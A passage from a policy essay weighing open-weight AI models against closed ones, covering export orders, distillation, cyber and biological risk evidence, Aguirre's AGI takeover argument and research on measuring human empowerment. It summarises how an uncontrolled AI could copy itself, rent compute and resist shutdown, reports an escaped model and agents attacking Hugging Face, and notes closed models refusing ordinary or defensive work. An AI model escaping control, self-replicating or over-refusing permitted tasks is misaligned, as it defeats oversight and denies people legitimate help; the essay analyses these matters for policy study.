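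The freedom to modify a model is easier to measure, because companies already use it. Anysphere built its own coding model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered only "limited flexibility". Most individuals don't have the skill or the data to modify a model themselves, so they benefit only if somebody else makes a version that suits them, such as a care adviser that asks about the father's wishes first.

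People who depend on a model that somebody else controls can lose access to it, as happened in June 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 as its most powerful public model, and three days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from it and from Mythos 5. Anthropic had no practical way to check the nationality of everyone on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* describes the order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of chips. Anthropic objected that the order was disproportionate because other companies' models had the same capability.

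Users lost access through no fault of their own, and Anthropic didn't want to cut them off. The suspension was temporary, since Vercel's customers were paying for Fable 5 again in July, but a hospital or newspaper that relied on the model would have had to find a replacement overnight. China's Zhipu AI released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day and cited the order as proof that nobody could rely on American models. The order could not have disabled copies of GLM-5.2 already downloaded.

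The owner of a closed service can also refuse a particular job. When Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, investigated a break-in that summer, American closed models refused to analyse the attacker's code. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead to review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

American law would make downloaded models hard to ban. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) explains that if the government puts a Chinese laboratory on its Entity List, American firms may need licences to export to it, but Americans can still download its published models. The president's emergency economic powers do not cover informational materials, and courts used this exemption to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

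Organizations are much easier than private people to discourage from using a model, because a company with government contracts can't ignore government pressure the way a private person can. In October the US government made public an order banning DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies, and Cursor has told Congress that it may phase out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the administration has also considered making companies disclose which Chinese models they use.

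### Who will make the next model?

Running a model takes far less compute than training one. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which is older and weaker than Kimi K3. If a university bought the 18 accelerators it needs to run Kimi K3, and each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training Kimi K2.5 on them would take about 25 years. The university could use and modify Kimi K3, but it would have to wait for a large company or a state to make a better model.

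If developers stopped releasing downloadable models, existing copies would keep working, but a four-month lag behind closed models would grow to 16 months within a year. A tenant could still use her copy to help her read her lease, but the model would soon be of little use to anyone who needed it to compete with a closed one.

The Chinese companies that make the best open models have reasons to stop releasing them openly. The committees say leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money, though state funds and subsidized compute help them bear the losses. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering AI export restrictions that would cover open weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds it uncertain whether these companies' business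 strategies can last.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have expected Beijing to force developers to close their models since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but developers have kept releasing open models. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called on an AI conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source".

The committees think the releases are a strategy to make other countries dependent on China, after which prices will rise. Stout doubts that a company could recover its losses by raising prices after giving its models away. He is right about copies that people already have, because the developer released them on free terms and can't start charging for them. But the developer can attach stricter terms to the next version, and customers who have built products around the earlier ones may find it easier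 to pay than to switch.

Open models may also depend on closed ones through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Stout, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if such claims are true, open models depend largely on closed laboratories' spending. In that case, open models would fall further behind if closed laboratories got better at catching fake accounts or stopped offering their best models to the public.

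Closed laboratories also learn more from their users. They can see what millions of people ask and where their models fail, and train the next version on that. When thousands of organizations run their own copies of an open model, this information stays with each of them. This is partly why *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) concludes that open releases won't make access to AI democratic unless public institutions step in. Users could pool what they learn, but the dissident would have to share conversations she wanted to keep private.

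A wider choice of suppliers would make holders less dependent on any one of them. Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI publish open models in the United States, although Uren says American open models aren't as good as Chinese ones. The committees want the government to close this gap by giving American developers public compute and lawful access to frontier models for training, and by having federal agencies become their customers.

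### Do free models discourage investment?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works for OpenAI, thinks open models undermine the investment that produces better ones. Stout quotes him as calling them "inherently decelerationist" for this reason. Ball also argues that a world dominated by open weights ends in "full AI communism", with the state supplying AI as public infrastructure.

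To illustrate how the first part could work with made-up numbers, suppose a company spends $2 billion to train a model and earns $500 million a month from it, after running costs, until an equally good free model appears. If that takes four months, the company breaks even. If it takes three, the company loses $500 million, and its investors may not pay for another model. If private investors stop funding models altogether, only the state can pay for new ones.

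Stout replies that free products don't usually destroy an industry. Linux does much of what Windows does, and companies built Android and most of cloud computing on it. They made their money from other things, such as applications and distribution. He also thinks Ball contradicts himself, because customers who find the best models worth paying for won't switch to free ones.

This last argument isn't quite right. A model might be worth $10 billion to its users over its lifetime and still lose money for its developer, because most of the benefit comes after a free equivalent is available. Governments grant patents to deal with the same problem. The comparison with Linux is also limited. Volunteers could write Linux a little at a time, but Artzi points out that training a model costs far more in hardware and energy than open-source projects usually do.

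But the evidence so far supports Stout. In August, when open models processed most of the tokens on Vercel's service, Anthropic alone received 64% of the spending. A lag of several months seems to give closed laboratories plenty of time to earn money from their best models. Ball's argument would be much stronger if the lag shrank to a few weeks.

The committees' plan for public compute and federal customers would bring some of the state involvement that Ball predicts, and two Republicans chair the committees. But it is far from communism, because private companies would still develop the models. It also matters to people who use AI whether the state pays for open weights or runs its own service. A government that ran the service could read people's questions and deny them access. If it paid for a model and published the weights, it would have no more control over the copies than Moonshot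 has over Kimi K3.

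## What dangers does releasing a model create, and which does it reduce?

Nobody can take a model back from people who have downloaded it, and this independence protects criminals as well as dissidents. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that a developer that publishes its weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or strengthen safeguards on other people's copies. People can also remove the safeguards from their copies.

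The developer can't reliably correct mistakes either, which matters even when nobody means any harm. Suppose a model misreads a common abbreviation on prescriptions and recommends ten times the right dose. The owner of a closed service can fix this overnight for every hospital. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but each hospital has to notice and install it. Some hospitals may not know they use the model. As the House Homeland Security Committee points out, a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

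Testing before release is therefore worth more for an open model. Suppose an open model would bring $10 million a month in benefits but has a 2% chance of a hidden ability that would cause $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 million, so a test that reliably finds the problem is worth a delay of up to about two months. If the model were closed and its owner could switch it off after the first $100 million of damage, the expected damage would be only $2 million, and the same test would justify a delay of only about six days.

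A closed developer can lose control too, if someone steals or leaks its weights.

### The exchange of July 2026

In July 2026, reports that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open models set off a public argument about these risks. Technology companies responded on 24 July with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter hosted by Microsoft. More than 270 organizations had signed it by 3 August, according to *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026). Masnick (2026), of the technology blog Techdirt, notes that OpenAI and Google signed only after news coverage had focused on their absence. Anthropic did not sign.

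The signatories concede that developers can't control weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and respond to threats, and that outside researchers can examine an open model for weaknesses and develop safeguards. In their view, closed models are not safe by default, because thieves can breach them and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

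Amodei answered within days, in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has. He considers openness irrelevant to that, because the most dangerous model may be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry. He thinks open models may carry a higher risk of cyberattacks, biological attacks and alignment failures. But he doesn't think banning American businesses from using them would help, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

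Instead, he wants limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released. He rejects the idea that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories had made a weaker claim, that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a developer should have to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

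If a closed model fails the test, its owner can restrict the dangerous abilities to vetted customers and sell the rest, but the developer of an open model that fails can only retrain it or keep it closed. Alexander, who attacked OpenAI's plans for openness in 2015, writes in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. He thinks Amodei left readers to draw the obvious conclusion that required tests could keep the best open models off the internet without anyone calling it a ban.

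Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* objects that Amodei's remedies favour whoever already owns the compute. This is a fair criticism of the chip controls, which are meant to keep compute from competitors in China. It applies less to the tests, because the proposals Amodei welcomes would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

### How much risk one release adds

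A criminal who uses a downloaded model might have done the same harm with a search engine. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues propose judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what closed models and older tools already make possible. An analyst using their framework first names a specific threat, then assesses how serious it already is and how well existing defences work. The analyst next looks for evidence of what open models add, asks how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research available at the time was not good enough to measure marginal risk for several threats, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

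To take made-up numbers, suppose criminals hack into 100 hospitals a year with existing tools, and a new open model would raise that to 130. If hospitals use the same model to prevent 50 of those attacks, the release lowers the total to 80, even if the criminals use the new model every time.

Judging each release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists, can miss how risk accumulates, because each release changes the starting point for the next. Suppose every new open model leads to two more break-ins a year and helps no defenders. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release made little difference, but 30 releases would add 60 break-ins a year. Marginal risk is a sensible test for a single developer, but a government also has to consider the combined risk from a series of releases.

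Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, is more concerned with timing. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a frontier model first gaining a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. She expects dangerous abilities to spread eventually because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. She would rather use the buffer to prepare than rely on stopping the spread. Her approach works only if the preparations are finished before the buffer ends.

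### Attack and defence in computer security

UK AISI has estimated how long the buffer is in computer security. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI puts the buffer at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

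UK AISI warned that open models might not match the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. In July, the open model Kimi K3 was still well short of the frontier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which UK AISI wrote with CAISI, a US government testing centre, reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

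In August, Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company specifically trained it to find vulnerabilities. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored 84.5% on a test of finding them, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%, but only 54.4% on turning them into working attacks, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

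According to the House committees, an American AI developer, which they don't name in their foreword, reported in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. That would put the open model about five months behind, in line with UK AISI's estimate. The developer may have a commercial interest in making Chinese open models look dangerous, but US government testers also rated Zhipu's model the most capable open model yet at hacking.

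Open models are also cheaper, so the lag understates how useful they are to attackers. One attempt at UK AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a weaker open model. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. If a model succeeds one time in ten, as Kimi K3 did, ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of at least one success. UK AISI's simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but on a real network the failed attempts might alert somebody.

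Wide access to a model may make systems safer because when one person finds a security hole, the fix can protect everyone who installs it. Zhipu says it has identified 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company also held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Two weeks may be enough for a bank with a good security team to patch its systems, but a hospital whose scanner runs software from 2012 might need years because it has to replace the scanner.

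Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an open model helped the company investigate an attack. It reports that an autonomous system of AI agents broke into the company's servers, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The safeguards on closed models blocked the company's analysis because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Using the open model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, staff finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and they did so without sending the stolen credentials outside the company.

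Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It adds that this isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Closed developers could solve part of the problem by verifying defenders in advance, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their strongest hacking models, but the victim would still have to send its secrets to another company during an attack.

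Hugging Face did not know at first which model the attacker had used. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites preliminary accounts that it was an experimental OpenAI model that had escaped from a test. If they are right, a closed model was used in the attack, and an open model helped to investigate it. Attackers also use open models. The House committees cite public reports that whoever broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. To estimate the marginal risk of releasing that model, one would need to know whether the attacker would have failed without it.

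Mowshowitz argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that it is bad when attackers and defenders have the same model, and worse when attackers have a better one. Defenders are best off if they get the stronger model first. This is possible even if developers later publish equally capable weights, as long as closed laboratories give defenders access before then. For example, if the weights are published in September, a hospital's software supplier that gets access to a closed model in April has five months to look for security holes before criminals have an equally capable model.

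### Attack and defence in biology

Protecting a million people from a new virus takes much longer than sending a software fix to a million computers, which a company can do in a day. Amodei worries that capable models may let someone quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials. He thinks defence would take years even in the best case, and gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. UK AISI measured the lag only for hacking, but a similar lag in biology would leave far too little time to prepare.

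It is uncertain whether AI helps novices much in a laboratory. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues (not the group that tested models at Epoch AI) published a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core set of tasks, which was the trial's main measure. The difference was not statistically significant.

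This is a good design for measuring marginal risk, because someone without AI could still search the internet. But only about four people in one group and five in the other completed the core tasks, and a trial with numbers that small would usually miss even a doubling of the success rate. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. The result is evidence against the claim that those models could turn most beginners into virologists, but it is weak evidence about what a superhuman model could do for a trained biologist.

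Zuckerberg proposes controlling dangerous materials instead of knowledge. An attacker would still need equipment and ingredients, however much he learned from an AI. Checks on the companies that sell them, such as firms that make DNA to order, work equally well whether he used an open model, a closed model or a library. This is a good idea whatever one thinks of open weights. But it is a reason to stop worrying about models only if an attack requires something scarce enough to control, and Amodei fears that it won't.

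Developers could also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data of models with about 7 billion parameters. The models remained just as good at unrelated tasks and resisted long attempts to teach them the missing material. However, such a model could still use the information if someone gave it a document containing it. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as a promising way to make open models safer.

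Filtering dangerous information out of training data suits biology better than computer security. A model can help most users without being trained on ways to make a biological virus more dangerous, but a coding assistant has to be trained on security holes to avoid creating them. Filtering may also work less well on superhuman models, which might infer the missing facts from the ordinary biology in their training data.

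### Aguirre's argument about superhuman AI

With today's models, people worry mostly about what a user might do. Aguirre's greatest worry is what a much more capable model might do by itself. In *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity*, an essay he wrote for AI Frontiers in August 2025, he uses AGI to mean AI that matches or exceeds human experts across many fields while working unsupervised. He argues that releasing it would almost certainly lead to machines replacing people as the dominant beings on Earth. His argument has five steps:

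1. Copies of an AGI would spread widely after a release, a leak or a theft, because it would be useful and easy to copy.
2. Someone would soon remove its safeguards, as users did with Meta's Llama models.
3. Without safeguards, it could earn money, rent computers, copy itself and defend itself.
4. It would improve itself, because more ability helps with almost any goal and because AGIs would compete with one another.
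5. People can't copy or upgrade themselves, so they would fall behind and lose the ability to switch it off.

He compares such an AGI to invasive species like the cane toad, which has proved almost impossible to get rid of once established.

Experience with existing models supports the first two steps. Missing safeguards aren't enough for the third, because a model that refuses nothing may still do only what its user asks. Someone would have to tell it to act on its own, or it would need goals of its own. With enough users, someone seems likely to give that instruction. If ten million people have copies and one in a million tells theirs to survive and spread, there will be ten such AIs.

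What those ten could do depends on how much compute they can get. Kimi K3 already needs 18 specialized chips, and cloud companies can cut off a customer whose machines behave strangely, so a large model can't spread as easily as a toad or an ordinary computer virus. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked through a swarm of temporary computing environments, and their control system moved itself between public services. Those agents did not have to move the model's weights, which would have been much harder, though a more capable AI might manage it.

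Alexander thinks the threat of a takeover by open models is limited, because the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead for several years. If the closed models were aligned, an escaped open model would have to overcome stronger models that were already in place. He is less worried than he was in 2015 and now describes himself as neutral on open weights. But he also says nobody currently knows how to align AI. And in biology, even a stronger defender may not be able to stop a weaker attacker.

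Aguirre argues that AGI would help terrorists and rogue states more than it would help defenders, because the United States and its allies already have excellent physicists and virologists. This underestimates the defenders, since a government could run millions of copies of the same model while a terrorist group ran a few. His argument is more convincing for threats where one successful attack is enough.

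Much of the replacement Aguirre describes could also happen without a release. Firms and ministries could hand work and decisions to a closed AGI for the same reasons as to an open one, and he expects even a well-controlled AGI to speed up the replacement of human workers. The main difference is that a government could order a few companies to shut down a closed system, if it acted while it still had the power, but could not shut down millions of copies around the world. His argument therefore gives a strong reason not to release an AI that nobody can control, but keeping the same AI closed would leave people relying on the owner's security and good intentions. Aguirre concludes that nobody should build AGI until people can keep it under control.

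### American policy in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the US government has not banned open-weight models. Reuters reported in November that officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. The government has been stricter with some closed models. The Commerce Department's June order applied to two models whose weights Anthropic had never published.

Lawmakers are trying to encourage American open models and discourage Chinese ones. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that in November, the chairmen of two House committees called for banning Chinese models from all federal systems and contract work, and removing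 them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids. Private companies could still use them elsewhere.

A House bill called the FRONTIER Act would apply whether or not a developer publishes its weights. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a seventeenth of that. A threshold based on training compute can therefore miss an open model that becomes capable with less compute, for example through distillation, which is an argument for testing what models can do.

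Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and it's unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Companies are already lobbying both winners and losers. On 2 December, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported an appeal from the Business Software Alliance, which argues that open models lower costs across many industries.

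The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* suggests giving the leading laboratories the antitrust exemption they want so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. This would provide the tests Amodei wants and the open models the letter's signatories want, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

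### Could the government enforce a ban?

The Atlantic Council asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company that runs one on its own servers, to an American start-up's improved version, or to a version hosted in Europe. Inspectors can't easily see what a company runs on its own machines. Improved versions are a harder problem, because the law would have to define how much a start-up must change a Chinese model before it counts as American.

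A ban would mostly affect people who obey it, including many start-ups. The Atlantic Council cites a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator in which nearly half of the founders who answered used open-weight models in their products. A criminal with a copy of a banned model on his own computer could keep using it. A ban might therefore reduce American dependence on Chinese developers, which is the House committees' main concern, but it would do little against cyberattacks or biological weapons.

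Courts could also object to regulation of model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but he recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system.

Governments have more control over a model before its release. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and training one takes many advanced chips. The United States could also require its own developers to pass a test before publishing weights. It cannot require this of Zhipu or Moonshot, so Amodei concludes that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological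 weapons may be possible, because China has as much reason to fear a pandemic as anyone. But Zhipu has already published GLM-5.3, so any agreement could cover only later models.

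## What besides openness could decide between replacement and empowerment?

A model can pass every safety test before release and still be useful mainly for doing people's jobs without them. Many people on both sides of the openness dispute therefore think something else matters more, such as what developers build AI to do, whom it serves, who owns the machines, or how fast it arrives.

### Building AI to help workers

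The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks AI developers are pursuing the wrong goal. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by asking whether anyone could tell its answers from a person's. *Income Inequality, Cause and Cure* (2022) quotes Brynjolfsson's argument that researchers have pursued human-like AI ever since, and that doing so to excess leads into a trap in which workers lose bargaining power as machines become better substitutes for them, and depend more on whoever controls the machines. If AI instead extends what workers can do, employers still need them, so workers can insist on a share of what they produce.

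In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) proposes removing the excess incentives to automate rather than slowing technology down. Taxes can create such an incentive. Suppose a worker costs $100 a day and software that does the same job costs $110. A 20% tax on wages, with no tax on software, raises the worker's cost to $120, so the firm automates even though the worker is cheaper before tax.

In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) blame the shortage of pro-worker technology, which makes human skills more valuable, on the incentives of firms and developers, a tendency to stay on the existing path, and a widespread belief in automation for its own sake. They consider nine policies, including tax reform, investment in AI for health care and education, and giving workers property rights in their expertise. They distinguish technologies that make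 workers more productive, make machines more productive, automate tasks, let less skilled people do expert work, or create new tasks. Only those that create new tasks are unambiguously good for workers, because they create demand for new expertise. Letting beginners do expert work helps the beginners but can lower the experts' pay, as happens when software does the hard parts of bookkeeping.

Critics doubt that anyone can apply these categories in advance. Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, writes that he doesn't know what pro-worker AI is and, having read the paper, isn't sure anybody does. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) adds that it is hard for officials to steer a technology's effect on jobs because millions of business decisions shape it. This is a good objection to having officials pick inventions but a weaker one to tax reform, because a government can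 stop rewarding firms for automating without predicting which inventions will help workers.

The larger problem is that these policies only work if people still have something to add. If the software in the example cost $5 a day instead of $110, no plausible tax change would save the job. Superhuman AI would probably also be better than people at most of the new tasks it created. Designing AI to augment workers could therefore help a lot before superhuman AI arrives, but it would help much less afterwards unless developers deliberately limited what they built.

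Openness doesn't determine whether a model replaces people or empowers them. A nurses' association could turn an open model into a training aid that no large company would bother to make, and a hospital chain could use the same model to employ fewer nurses. The hospital chain probably has more money to spend on adapting the model.

### Tools instead of agents

Aguirre proposes such a limit in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, his essay against building superhuman AI for now. He is concerned about systems that combine autonomy, generality and high capability. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but narrow and weak, and DeepMind's AlphaGo was highly capable but could only play Go. He calls systems like these two "Tool AI" and would let companies keep building them. He would allow systems that combine two of the properties under careful management, but would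 prohibit building those with all three until people knew how to control them.

People would make the important decisions themselves. Where a tool acts on its own, its developer would have to estimate how likely it is to exceed its limits and justify that estimate, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. The likelihood would have to be very small, because even a one in a million chance of failure per copy per day would produce about ten failures a day across ten million copies. Aguirre hopes that developers could eventually prove mathematically that, for example, a person can always switch a system off. At present such proofs work only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

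Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by stopping there. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Biologists could use many more tools like it and still be in charge. Cures would take longer to arrive, which he acknowledges is a real drawback. He also expects tools to raise productivity without destroying wages, because wages in Korinek's models collapse only once automation goes too far. But in Korinek and Suh's "bout of automation" scenario, automation goes too far well before AI does every job. Aguirre also expects tools to displace a great many workers, and thinks some form of universal income or assets would be necessary.

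The main objection is that a good enough tool is easy to turn into an agent. A short program can ask a model what to do next, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Aguirre admits that making AI much better in one respect tends to improve it in the others, and that it may be hard to keep a very general and capable system from becoming autonomous. He suggests training models to be bad at planning, or to avoid questions about what action to take. This would often annoy users, and a firm whose staff approve every step could lose business to one that lets an agent act without approval. So the limit would have to be a law that applies to every competitor, which is why he also wants caps on compute.

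Open release conflicts with this plan more than with any of the others. The owner of a closed model can watch for customers who run it in a loop and cut them off. Someone with the weights can write the loop, train away the model's reluctance to plan, and make the developer's failure estimate meaningless. Aguirre therefore wants strict limits on releasing powerful models, though he expects any ability developers create to spread eventually. The conflict is much smaller for narrow tools. If a model can only predict protein shapes, downloading it does not bring it much closer to being an agent.

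### An AI that serves its user

Zuckerberg puts more weight on whose goals the AI pursues. He complains that one leading model refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. Under his approach, the AI would help write the letter, because people reasonably disagree about testing and the company's opinion should not matter.

Aguirre wants something similar, although he disagrees with Zuckerberg about whether to build superhuman AI at all. He proposes assistants that owe their users a fiduciary duty, as lawyers do their clients, and so would put the user's interests before the provider's. Public bodies, non-profits or certified companies would supply them. He expects assistants to become less loyal by default, since companies can make money by steering people's attention and purchases. Users, like the woman choosing a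 care home, may not notice the steering.

Even a loyal assistant has to know what its user wants, but people's goals change and are often unclear. Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by training AI to increase what a person *could* do, without guessing what she will choose.

### Measuring empowerment in bits

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even if they have no bottle to open, because it's good to be prepared. Researchers measure this preparedness as the most information that a person's actions can carry about what happens later:

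empowerment = the maximum of I(actions; later states)

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another, and the maximum is over all the ways the person might choose her actions. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that if chance plays no part, this is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes she can bring about. In base 2, four outcomes give 2 bits and sixteen give 4. A reliable light switch gives 1 bit. A switch that does the opposite of what she wants one time in ten gives only about half a bit, and one that works at random gives none. The measure counts what she could do, so leaving the light off doesn't lower it.

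Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used a version of this measure to train assistants that suggest computer code. Their method works in four steps:

1. Take a finished program and cut it off at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how likely each possible continuation from the real program was.
3. Choose the longest continuation whose overall likelihood stays above a threshold.
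4. Train the assistant to suggest exactly that much and then stop.

Suppose the next three words have likelihoods of 90%, 90% and 80%, and the fourth has 20%. The first three together have a likelihood of about 65%, and adding the fourth cuts it to 13%. With a threshold of 50%, the assistant would learn to write the first three words and leave the fourth to the programmer. The idea is that predictable text is boilerplate, while an unpredictable word marks a decision she should make.

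In a double-blind study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an ordinary one limited to short suggestions. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), but people accepted a larger share of them (8.1%, compared with 6.2%) and deleted less of the code they had accepted. In a separate test with another AI model playing the programmer, one of the assistants trained this way more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the best alternative.

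The study is small, and all the programming problems came from competitions. People may have liked the assistant mainly because it interrupted them less. The assistant also takes over whatever a model can predict, a limitation that matters more for stronger AI. A model that knew a programmer very well might predict most of her decisions too, and the assistant would then learn to make them for her.

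The measure of empowerment can reward the wrong kind of influence. Suppose an assistant can give a woman who uses a wheelchair one of two remote controls. One opens any of four doors, and the other sets a lamp to any of sixteen colours. The lamp remote gives her 4 bits of empowerment and the door remote gives her 2, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment would give her the lamp remote. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this preference can be arbitrarily bad for the person.

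They also consider measuring how much a person's actions reveal about her goal. If someone rewired the remote so that every button opened the wrong door, an observer who knew the wiring could still work out which door she wanted. The measure would stay the same even though she never got through that door. They conclude that an assistant has to be judged by whether people attain their goals, but they don't claim that this alone would be a safe objective.

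### Helping one person at another's expense

A person's options often depend on other people, so increasing one person's can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this in a simulation on a grid of five squares by five. A user and a bystander each try to reach targets, while an assistant moves boxes that block their way. The researchers trained some assistants to maximize the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then counted how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random, using 100 layouts for each level of ability:

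| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% of layouts | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Figures near 50% are hard to interpret, because an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander might also leave the bystander worse off than a random assistant would in about half the layouts. But 96% is much too high to explain that way. Yang and colleagues think the assistant with the 96% figure treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, so it kept freezing the bystander. In another layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no reason to go to that corner.

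The assistant that inferred its user's goal is closer to what Zuckerberg proposes, and with the greatest abilities it did by far the most harm to the bystander. Zuckerberg could answer that in his world the bystander would have an agent too. The simulation didn't include one, and its bystander also couldn't learn, complain or bargain. A second agent would help if the two were about equally strong, but the person with less compute could still be harmed as the bystander was.

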